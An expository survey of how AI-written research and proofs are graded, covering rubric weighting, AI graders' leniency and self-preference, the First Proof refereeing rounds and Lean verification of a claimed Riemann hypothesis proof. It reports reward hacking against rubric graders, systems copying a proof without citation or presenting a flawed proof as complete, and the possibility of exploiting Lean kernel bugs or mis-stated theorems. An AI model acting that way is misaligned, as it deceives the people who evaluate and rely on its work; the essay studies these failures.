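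PaperBench has a cheaper version that grades only code. With the same agent software, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that there are "many different realizations of our paper rubrics which are no less valid".

The length of the list can also act as a hidden weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) shows that when all items have equal weight, several about style can outweigh one about factual correctness. A tree prevents this, because splitting a leaf into ten smaller ones leaves its branch's weight unchanged. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, prevents it by fixing each category's weight in advance. But PaperBench also averages scores across papers, and its rubrics have between 69 and 1,963 leaves, so an average leaf in the shortest rubric counts about 28 times as much as one in the longest.

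*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats weights as testable claims. A panel of experts decides which requirements are essential. The first check is whether those requirements have the largest weights, and the second is how much of its score a submission keeps after failing one of them. Submission A failed only one requirement, reproducing the new method's results, and it keeps 75% of its score under the first set of weights and 50% under the second. Anyone who thinks those results are the point of the paper should find 75% too high. The panel's judgement also depends on its members' tastes, but several people have now looked at the weights.

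In practice the weights may matter less than the example suggests. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which grades AI agents on investment banking tasks, recalculated its ranking under other weights, including tripling the weight of one category at a time. No model moved by more than one place. This is good evidence that weights matter little in rankings that average over many tasks, because a model that is better at most things stays ahead under most weights. It is weaker evidence for single submissions, or for models with very different strengths.

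### Marking proofs out of seven

Competition proofs suit rubrics because markers already give points for specific steps. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofBench, a set of 435 AI-written solutions to 145 problems from six competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and five people with Olympiad-level experience used the schemes to score the solutions from 0 to 7. They could depart from a scheme when a proof took a valid route that the scheme didn't cover. More than one expert graded 41% of the solutions, and on those the scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

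Six models then graded the same solutions with different amounts of help. The table shows the average gap, in points, between the experts' scores and those of five of the models.

| Grader | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
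| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did. It also brought their errors closer together, to between 1.0 and 1.3 points for all but GPT-4o. Much of o3's gain came from overscoring bad proofs less. Without either aid, it scored proofs in the 0–2 range 1.7 points too high on average. Its ranking of the solutions to each problem improved much less, with Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones) rising only from 0.44 to 0.50.

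Other design choices made less difference. The strongest grader, o3, did best when told to accept valid alternatives to the marking scheme, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better when told to follow it strictly. Asking a model to criticise and revise its own grade barely helped. Taking the median of five o3 runs reduced the error to 0.93.

This last version is also useful for choosing between proofs. When it picked one of 16 attempts at each of 29 new problems, experts gave its picks 4.14 points on average. Perfect picks would have averaged 4.62. o3's picks averaged 2.48 when it could only label each proof correct or incorrect, and so couldn't rank proofs with the same label.

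However, the AI grader and the experts used the same marking schemes, which set out what each step was worth. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a new scheme, even one written by the same model from the same prompt as the original, its scores moved further from the experts'. Some of the original agreement therefore came from sharing a scheme. Experts with a different scheme would probably have agreed less with the AI, and perhaps with each other.

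### Where AI graders are kinder than people

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI graders on university-level proofs. Five models attempted 272 problems, and 48 experts scored the results on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. The AI graders used two rubrics. The expert rubric lets a proof skip steps that any specialist would know, while the course-specific rubric follows the textbook and penalises proofs that use advanced theorems without deriving them.

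Switching rubrics hardly changed the correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts', which was 0.69 with the expert rubric and 0.67 with the course-specific one. Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that the model's own standard for a correct proof overrides its instructions. But the experts had used only the expert rubric, so a grader that followed the course-specific one faithfully might well have matched them less closely. Either GPT-5.2 Pro ignored the difference between the rubrics, or following them faithfully would rarely have led to different scores. Having people grade some of the proofs under both rubrics would help to show which explanation is right.

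The evidence of leniency is clearer.

| Grader | All proofs passed | Passed, of those the experts failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 also failed 12.3% of the proofs that the experts passed. These errors partly offset the proofs it passed and the experts failed, which is part of the reason its overall pass rate looks close to theirs. A benchmark that reports only average scores could therefore look well calibrated even if its grader misjudges a large share of individual proofs.

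AI graders were most lenient in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in that field accept standard steps without a derivation, while the models mark proofs down unless every step is written out.

Some individual grading errors are hard to excuse. One "proof" broke off mid-word after restating the theorem and giving a plan to prove both directions separately. Five AI graders gave it between 0.5 and 0.75. Another proof assumed the statement it was trying to prove. The human expert gave it 0.5, and all seven AI graders gave it full marks. Ma and colleagues found a similar weakness in their best grader, which sometimes rewarded proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme even when the proofs'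 central claims were false.

AI graders may also favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using tasks where a program can check each requirement, so taste plays no part. Some graders were over 50% more likely to pass an output on a requirement it had failed if the output was their own. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective rubrics, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Combining several graders reduced the bias but did not remove it.

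In ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high, but its scores for o3's proofs were almost exactly right on average. Gemini's proofs may themselves be part of the reason, because o3 and DeepSeek-R1 also overrated them, though by less. The strongest grader, o3, scored its own proofs slightly too low.

Features unrelated to quality can also affect grades. A grader that compares two items may prefer whichever comes first, which is a concern for benchmarks built on pairs, such as TASTE. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes a study in which models favoured economics papers from elite institutions, though it marks the details of that summary for double-checking. Removing names before grading is a simple precaution.

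### Showing a grader earlier reviews

First Proof relied on human referees, which becomes difficult when hundreds of proofs arrive at once. The Ramanujan Challenge, a contest on ten research problems in number theory, received 228 submissions in July and August 2026, with 4,802 pages of proofs and over a million lines of code. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, describe the AI-assisted pipeline that the organisers built to grade them:

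1. A script runs the Python code and records what happens.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol summarises the written proof and lists its problems. Claude Opus 5 separately does the same for the code, without seeing the proof.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol compares the two reviews and lists any conflicts.
4. A human reads the submission with the help of these reviews and gives the proof and the code separate verdicts.

The evaluator grades each proof "correct", "partial" or "major issues". "Partial" covers proofs with a gap that is not central, so the evaluator still has to decide what is central. Someone also has to confirm that any Lean code states the right problem.

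Sorani and colleagues tested whether the earlier reviews affect an AI grader by having Claude Opus 5 judge the submissions to the eight questions with known answers, once without the reviews and once with them. They warned it that the reviews might be wrong. The table compares its verdicts with the human ones for 137 proofs and 120 sets of code.

| Claude's verdict | Proofs, alone | Proofs, with reviews | Code, alone | Code, with reviews |
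|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the human's | 65.7% | 66.4% | 45.8% | 58.3% |
| More lenient | 31.4% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| Stricter | 2.9% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 29.2% |

The reviews made Claude much stricter. For proofs, this barely changed how often it agreed with the human, because it made 18 fewer lenient errors and 17 more strict ones. But the most dangerous mistake, calling a flawed proof correct, fell from 32 cases without the reviews to 8 with them. The added strictness is not surprising, since each review came with a list of problems but no list of strengths.

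For code, Claude agreed with the human evaluators more often when it had the reviews, but its agreement without them was low. The evaluators rated 65 of the 120 sets of code "partial", so a grader that rated every submission "partial" would have agreed with them 54% of the time. That is higher than Claude's agreement rate without the reviews and nearly as high as its rate with them.

The human verdicts are also not fully independent of the pipeline. The evaluators could read the AI reviews and ask a GPT model questions as they worked, so the same reviews may have swayed Claude and the humans in the same direction. Only one person graded each proof or set of code, so there is no human agreement rate to compare with Claude's 66%.

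### What strictness costs

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested AI graders on research proposals. They took submissions to the ICLR conference from 2022 to 2026 and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results. They kept 1,099 proposals on which the original reviewers had largely agreed, 641 of them sound and 458 unsound. Twelve models then judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis.

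With a standard prompt, the models on average approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals and rejected 8.2% of the sound ones. With a stricter prompt, which instructed them to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of the unsound proposals but rejected 63.8% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under the stricter prompt.

Applied to the whole set, these averages look like this:

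| | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved (of 641) | 588 | 232 |
| Unsound proposals approved (of 458) | 339 | 91 |
| Unsound share of approved proposals | 37% | 28% |

If the models approved everything, 42% of approved proposals would be unsound, so the standard prompt filters out very little. The strict prompt does somewhat better, but it rejects another 356 sound proposals. We can score the models by averaging the share of sound proposals they approve and the share of unsound ones they reject, so that guessing scores 50%. They get 59% with the standard prompt and 58% with the strict one. The strict prompt mostly made the models less willing to approve proposals, with little effect on how well they could tell sound ones from unsound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, improving from 63% to 69%.

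The original labels come from reviewers who had read the whole paper, including the results, so Ho and colleagues also asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. With the standard prompt, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals that these experts called unsound, compared with 65.3% of those that the original labels marked as unsound in the same subset. The reviewers' knowledge of the results is therefore unlikely to explain the models' optimism. Only one expert judged each proposal, so we don't know how well a second expert would have done at the same task.

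The models can detect severe design flaws. When Ho and colleagues inserted a severe mismatch between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models are less reliable on subtler flaws, which are where a research group would most want help. Real proposals may well be even harder to judge than those in the benchmark, which left out proposals with middling scores.

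### Whether rubrics remove subjectivity

A rubric moves most of the discretion in grading from the grader to the person who writes the rubric, who chooses the items, the weights and the meaning of words like "central". Grading with a rubric therefore still involves discretion, though people sometimes present rubrics as a way to make grading objective.

Defenders of rubrics can reply that this is a large improvement. An author who fixes the weights before seeing any submissions can't adjust them to suit a favourite. The choices are also written down, so a critic can change the weights and recalculate the scores. The NIH panels, by contrast, worked out their standards in conversation, and each panel ended up with different standards.

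There is good evidence that narrow questions make AI graders more consistent. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in real papers and had models from three companies decide whether AI-written reviews had caught each one. All three agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 cases. But it is much easier to decide whether a review mentions a known error than whether a paper is important, and graders can agree on every item in a rubric that leaves out the most important criterion.

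The omissions become a bigger problem when developers use the rubric to train a model, because training rewards whatever raises the score, including tricks that the rubric's author never considered. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways this goes wrong. In one, the grader makes mistakes and the model learns to produce answers that trigger them, which a better grader helps with. In the other, the grader applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric has gaps. Strong AI judges using the rubric preferred a trained model's answers to the original model's, but similar judges preferred the original's answers when they compared the two without the rubric. The trained model met more of the listed requirements but got worse at unlisted ones, such as being accurate and concise.

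The judges without a rubric could also be wrong, since AI graders are easily misled by well-presented proofs. But their errors would more likely hide the problem than create it, because a model trained to get high grades should also score well with these judges.

Developers have some partial remedies. PaperBench's agents never saw the rubric, although a model trained on many similar tasks could learn what their rubrics usually contain. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't optimise for a fixed list. It also regrades the answers with a stronger model from another family, to measure how much the training grader has come to overrate them. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training starts.

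For research, it would help to have an expert who has not seen the rubric give some of the same work an overall grade. If the rubric scores keep rising and the expert's grades don't, the system is probably learning to score well on the rubric without doing better research. This check relies on the single, subjective verdict that the rubric was supposed to replace, but only for a small sample.

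## First Proof, where mathematicians referee AI proofs

Gonzalez and colleagues found that even fairly strict AI graders passed more than a third of the university-level proofs that experts had failed. Research proofs are harder to check, so First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, asks specialists to referee them. It held three rounds in 2026 and changed the rules each time.

| | February | June | October |
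|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the human proofs | about 5 pages or less | up to 8 pages | up to 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | whoever took part | the organisers | the organisers |
| Systems formally graded | none | 4 | 5 |
| Form of the verdict | informal discussion | one of four grades, issued by editors | average marks for correctness, exposition and attribution |

Each round had ten problems, all from mathematicians who had solved them but not yet published the solutions, so no AI system could look up the answers. The organisers test only proofs because they don't yet have a concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures.

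### February: the companies grade themselves

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten problems from their own research, kept the answers encrypted for about a week, and invited anyone to try the problems with AI. They had no funding, and none of them worked for an AI company during the project. They set no formal grading scheme and had not arranged for experts to read the attempts. An expert has to read each one because a question can have several correct proofs or counterexamples.

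With no one to settle which proofs were correct, the companies announced their own scores. OpenAI posted answers to all ten problems, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI later concluded that one of the six, its answer to the second problem, was wrong, after comments from the organisers and analysis by other mathematicians. Google DeepMind also claimed six for its research agent, Aletheia, counting a problem as solved if most of the experts it consulted thought so. The experts disagreed about the eighth problem, so requiring unanimity would have lowered Aletheia's score to five.

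People also disagreed about how much of the work was the AI's own. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls this "strictly against the rules of the project". The February paper is less clear about the rules. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted to know what AI could do "without an expert in the loop", but they asked participants only to share a complete transcript if possible, and enforced no rules about how people took part. According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, the organisers also found some of the answers nearly impossible to vet.

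### June: thirty referees and four grades

In June the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them without further input. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which got a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, software that splits up a task, calls a model many times and checks its work. These were UCLA's Moonshot, Princeton's Momus, and ProofCouncil, which was built mainly at ETH Zürich and Aarhus University.

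Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them read each of the 39 solutions, which had code names such as Ocelot and Badger so that the referees wouldn't know which system had written them. The editors, who could see the systems' names, then read the referees' reports and made the final decision on each solution.

ProofCouncil passed six problems, Moonshot and ChatGPT five each, and Momus one. Between them, the four systems passed seven of the ten. Momus had two disadvantages. Its team found signs that timeouts had corrupted parts of the run, and it uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that had failed all ten problems in the organisers' preliminary tests. The organisers had not tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the main model behind the other three systems, because OpenAI did not offer it with a guarantee to retain no data.

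Nature called this the first test to combine research-level problems, no overlap with training data and formal grading by mathematicians. It also reported that the AI systems fell short of top mathematicians, but First Proof did not compare the two. Each contributor had solved their own problem, sometimes over several months, but nobody tried all ten in a day.

A solution passed if the editors' decision was "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions". The line between minor and major revisions depended on whether a referee would need to see another expert's correction, and a correct, comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions. The second rule kept most questions of taste out of the pass mark, but it surprised some people. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, a behind-the-scenes account of the project, Gilbert wrote that the proofs would "have to get citations correct", and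 admitted forgetting what "major revisions" covered.

### Correct proofs with serious faults

The second problem is an example of what the rule allowed. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band. For First Proof, he restated the question for surfaces made of stretched triangles, so that nobody could apply his theorem directly. Before the test he wrote that an AI would have to invent its own proof or recognise that his was relevant and translate it. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his.

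All three systems that passed had translated Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil's solution (2A) adapted parts of his paper line by line and even kept its labels for points, but did not cite it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have immediately rejected a human author's paper for this. Moonshot's solution (2B) cited two older authors but not Schwartz. One referee wrote that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not" cited, and the editors say readers can deduce who this referee is. Both solutions received a verdict of minor revisions.

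That is defensible as a verdict on correctness, since the translation was real mathematical work and Schwartz had said in advance that it was one way to solve the problem. 2A also included a construction with six triangles that surprised its referees. But a reader who sees only that three systems solved the problem would probably credit them with more originality than they showed. Schwartz thought a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

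Moonshot's answer to the seventh problem, 7B, was correct but badly written, because it was far too long and relied throughout on the word "admissible" without defining it. The referees agreed that it did not meet publication standards, and one recommended major revisions, but the editors applied the rule and graded it "minor revisions". *From Solvers to Research*, nine of whose authors worked on Moonshot, acknowledges that this grade does not mean a solution is ready to publish.

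The third problem raises the question of how much of an answer counts as a solution. Take a weighted average of coin flips that each come up 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the average is at least p with probability at least p. Nobody knows the full answer. The contributors had proved the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k and, when k is at least 6, for p = 2/k. It also found counterexamples for all values between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2.

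Neither result contains the other. ProofCouncil missed the connection to a known conjecture that the contributors considered their main idea, but part of its result appeared to be new. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so this became one of the seven "solved" problems. Counting it seems fair because the question was open-ended, though it uses the word "solved" loosely.

The decision also became a precedent. A group at UCLA later reported in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that its new system, Ansatz, had passed all ten June problems. The paper describes nine complete solutions, accepted by a language model rather than a panel of referees, and counts a partial answer to the third problem as a pass.

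### Major revisions or rejection

The editors used "major revisions" for solutions that had a flaw in how they carried out their strategy, if the flaw would take significant work to fix. They reserved rejection for strategies that were "not clearly salvageable". Of two solutions with a similar fault, one received major revisions and the other was rejected.

ProofCouncil's answer to the eighth problem, 8A, relied on a supposedly known fact about matroids, which are structures that generalise linear independence. It cited two sources for this fact, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but even after a long discussion they had only some ideas for proving it. According to the UCLA paper, two referees recommended major revisions and one recommended rejection, and the editors rejected the solution.

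ChatGPT's answer to the tenth problem, 10C, cited a paper for its main technical step without explaining how to apply it. One referee placed the solution "between requiring major revisions and outright rejection", and said that the approach works but that completing it was "by no means obvious or routine". All three referees and the editors settled on major revisions.

The referees of 10C had more reason to believe that someone could complete the proof, so the two decisions are compatible. But a lemma that is probably true, and that experts have ideas for proving, could also count as "salvageable", and most of 8A's referees seem to have thought so. The choice of grade had little effect, because both grades were fails and another system's answer to the eighth problem had already received "major revisions". The same amount of discretion at the pass mark would have changed the headline result.

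### How often the June referees agreed

The UCLA paper lists all 100 referee recommendations, which is enough to calculate how often referees agreed. A solution with two referees gives one pair to compare and a solution with three gives three, for a total of 83 pairs. In the table, chance agreement is how often two recommendations drawn at random from the relevant solutions would match.

| Question | Pairs that agreed | Chance agreement | Kappa |
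|---|---|---|---|
| Does the solution pass? (all 39) | 81 of 83 (98%) | 51% | 0.95 |
| Which of the four grades? (all 39) | 68 of 83 (82%) | 32% | 0.73 |
| Does the mathematics need correcting? (the 17 that passed) | 25 of 39 (64%) | 61% | 0.08 |

Only 7B's referees disagreed about whether it should pass. The kappa of 0.95 is far above the 0.34 for the NeurIPS committees in 2021. Pairs of referees still agree 97% of the time when Momus's solutions are excluded, so easy rejections don't explain the high agreement. A more likely reason is that the referees were mainly deciding whether a short proof worked, while a conference committee also has to decide whether a paper is interesting enough. The referees were also in the same building. They were supposed to discuss the mathematics only for clarification and reach their own judgements, but even those discussions could have made their verdicts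 more alike.

The last row of the table is less reassuring. The June report separates minor revisions for bad citations from those for a mathematical error or gap. In 8 of the 17 solutions that passed, at least one referee wanted the mathematics corrected while another thought it was right. Overall, the referees agreed on whether the mathematics needed correcting barely more often than chance would predict.

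Some of these gaps may depend on what a referee knows. One referee of 2B flagged a step as unclear, though it follows immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. The sample is also small and includes only proofs that had already passed. Agreement on such proofs is harder for the same reason that grant reviewers struggle to rank the best applications. Still, the referees were much better at agreeing that a proof was basically right than on whether anything in it needed fixing.

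The June report says all the referees of solutions 1B and 1C asked for minor revisions, but the UCLA paper lists one "essentially flawless" grade for each. Using the June report's version would raise the kappa for the four grades to 0.79 and leave the other two rows unchanged.

The editors were also inconsistent. ChatGPT's and Momus's answers to the seventh problem, 7C and 7D, received the same set of recommendations: one "essentially flawless", one minor revisions for citations and one minor revisions for mathematics. Yet the editors rated 7C essentially flawless and gave 7D minor revisions. They may have been swayed by the writing, since some referees thought 7C was close to how mathematicians like to see results written, and 7D used notation that most mathematicians would consider wrong. Better writing is a reason to prefer 7C, but purely stylistic objections weren't supposed to rule out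 the top grade, and one referee of 7C had found a mathematical error or gap.

The referees could agree closely and still be wrong, and Fukui argues that correctness is what referees are least able to guarantee in long proofs. First Proof's referees had better conditions than a journal's, since solutions were limited to twelve pages and each referee wrote only three or four reports on average. They still needed to be specialists. ChatGPT presented its answer to the fifth problem as complete, but it misquoted a theorem that holds "almost everywhere" as holding everywhere. All three referees rejected the answer, and the editors thought a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

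### October: three scores and negative marks

In October, thirty experts graded five systems on ten new problems, marking correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its referees' average was at least 0.5. This rule replaced the final decision that editors had made in June, so two solutions with identical marks could no longer receive different verdicts.

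| | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Adequate citations | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Cost of the run | $1,888 | $36 |

ProofCouncil now ran mainly on GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model in the other column. For exposition, ProofCouncil received full marks on four solutions but a negative average on about a third. First Proof describes exposition as generally weak across the systems.

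The totals do not show how many solutions were both correct and properly cited. The number must be six or seven for ProofCouncil, and could be anything from one to four for GPT-6 Astra. Journal editors would want both, so this combined count would be more useful than either total alone for judging how close a system is to publishable work. Anyone can work it out from the scores First Proof has published for each problem.

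Separate marks would have handled 2A better than a single grade did. The referees could have scored it high for correctness and low for attribution, and readers would have seen both. But the headline result still counts only correctness, so a system that copies a proof without credit loses nothing there.

The headline also omits the negative marks. First Proof introduced them because a wrong proof wastes the time of everyone who reads it, and it gave zero to blanks and to answers presented as partial. In June, by contrast, ProofCouncil's openly incomplete answer to the fourth problem and ChatGPT's answer to the fifth, which was wrongly presented as complete, had both simply been rejected. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should submit a proof only when the proof is more than 50% likely to be right.

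Siege, a harness from Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted only five solutions, three of which counted as correct. If it had also submitted five wrong ones, its headline score would still have been three. Suppose two systems each solve seven of ten problems perfectly, but one leaves the remaining three blank and the other submits nonsense for them. Their total marks could be 7 and 4, but both headline scores would be 7 out of 10. Developers who care mostly about the headline score still have a reason to make their systems guess.

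Of the other two systems, MerLean, a harness using OpenAI models, solved four problems and Humanize solved none. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), Humanize ran on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download.

Average marks can also hide disagreement. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67 on a problem about geodesic boundaries. Three referees could have given 1, 1 and 0, with one much less convinced than the others. If half marks were possible, they could also have given 1, 0.5 and 0.5, with nobody having serious doubts. The individual reports are public, so readers can check which happened.

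### Whether ProofCouncil improved by two problems or three

First Proof's October press release states that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model "each answered two more problems correctly than in the previous batch". This is right for the OpenAI model, which went from five to seven, but ProofCouncil went from six to nine, a gain of three.

The organisers most likely credited ProofCouncil with the sixth problem in June, although it had produced no answer. Errors from OpenAI's service had lasted longer than the harness was programmed to wait. The editors left the entry blank but wrote that ProofCouncil would plausibly have earned "essentially flawless", because it had done at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem and ChatGPT had earned that grade on this one. Scientific American reported "six or seven", which allows for either count. First Proof does not explain the count in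 the press release, so that count may also be a mistake, perhaps a confusion with the seven problems that the four June systems had solved between them.

The guess was reasonable, especially because Moonshot, which also ran on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had solved the sixth problem too. But a harness does not always do as well as the model inside it. In June, referees rejected Moonshot's answer to the tenth problem but asked for major revisions to ChatGPT's. In October, geodesic boundaries was the only problem that GPT-6 Astra passed and ProofCouncil did not.

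The June report also mentions, in a note on running times, that ChatGPT's own answer to the sixth problem came from a separate retry. If no retries had been allowed, ChatGPT would have had four passes and ProofCouncil six. The fairest remedy would have been to run ProofCouncil again on that problem and send the result to the referees.

Whether the count is six passes or seven makes little difference to the evidence of progress, because the problems, the scoring and the models inside ProofCouncil had all changed since June. Even if the two sets of problems were equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap as large as six versus nine out of ten about 30% of the time. But a system's score should come from work that the referees have read, and the seventh pass, if the organisers did count it, was for an answer that did not exist.

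### Who suggests the referees and who pays

In June, the contributors of each problem suggested its referees. This is a sensible way to find people who can check a proof in a narrow field, but they are likely to share the contributor's background and view of the problem. The contributors' quick opinions of the solutions helped the editors decide whether each solution needed two referees or three. The remark about 2B suggests that Schwartz refereed solutions to his own problem. He was probably the person best able to recognise his own argument, but he also had an obvious interest in whether it received credit.

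This should matter less for correctness than for novelty or elegance, where an expert may prefer work that resembles a friend's. There is some evidence that referees did not simply reward the contributor's approach. ProofCouncil's answer to the fifth problem, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, used a different approach from the human proof and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. First Proof could test for bias more directly by having someone other than the contributor choose one referee per problem and comparing that referee's marks with the others'.

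First Proof's funding has changed since February. By June it had accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a grant from Google.org was pending. Abouzaid and colleagues say they asked for donations from companies whose systems they were considering testing, and used the money to create problems and assess solutions, including modest research funding for each referee. None of this money went to the editors or directors. Contributors promised not to work or consult for AI companies between March and September. Foundations also gave money, and First Proof, now a registered charity, publishes its expenses.

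These safeguards complement each other fairly well, because the referees who benefited from company money did not know which system had written a solution, and the editors who did know received none of that money. They do less to protect earlier decisions, such as which systems may enter and what counts as a pass, because the organisers know who the donors are when they make them. For October, First Proof says only that it used the donations from Anthropic and OpenAI for "scientific and outreach activities", which is vaguer than the June commitment. Both companies had systems in that round.

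## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave to judgement

In October, First Proof needed thirty experts to judge answers to ten problems. A month later, volunteers certified a far longer proof in about a day, without anyone reading all of it.

Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He and Claude had written it in Lean, in 17,374,215 lines across 175,187 files. The accompanying four-page note does not contain the argument. Fukui recounts that Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the proof and thought it inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document, so he released only the code.

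The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main library of formal mathematics. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement.

### Four questions for a Lean proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had explained what to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. He wrote *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, mainly with AI-generated code in mind. The joint statement answers his four questions in turn:

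1. Does the formal statement match the intended one? Alpöge proved Mathlib's own version of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and relies only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
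4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted it, and so did several checkers by other people in other programming languages.

Comparing the theorem with a separate file is useful because somewhere in 17 million lines an author could define a different statement and give it the same name. An author can also declare an unproved claim to be an axiom, and the code will still compile. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, therefore listed the axioms the theorem depends on and found only Lean's three standard ones.

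Even these checks took some interpretation. Five files exceeded one checker's default step limit but passed when Sutherland raised it. Two older checkers declined the proof because they didn't support a construction it used, not because they found an error. A newer version of one of them, con-leche, accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes.

The kernel can have bugs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very good at finding them, and links to two August 2026 reports on such bugs. In principle, an AI could exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not seen an AI agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

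Breitner responded by supervising Claude in writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is consistent. Claude therefore helped write both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. A shared mistake would be a concern if these were the only checks. But Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and other people wrote checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof, so all of these checks would have had to fail for a false theorem to be accepted.

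### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose an AI system claims to have proved the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and supplies a Lean proof of this statement:

```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ,
    N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ (p - q)^2 ≤ 4
```

The formal statement is much weaker than the twin prime conjecture it appears to express. It seems to say that, however large N is, there are two different primes above N whose difference, squared, is at most 4, so they are at most 2 apart. But ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and in Lean subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 11 − 101 is 0. Any two primes therefore satisfy the last condition if the smaller one comes first, and a proof only needs the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. That proof would compile without unusual axioms, and every checker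 would accept it. Only someone who compared the formal statement with the conjecture would notice the problem.

A Lean expert would probably spot this in a minute, but some statements are much longer. According to Buzzard, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's statement needs around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked those for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

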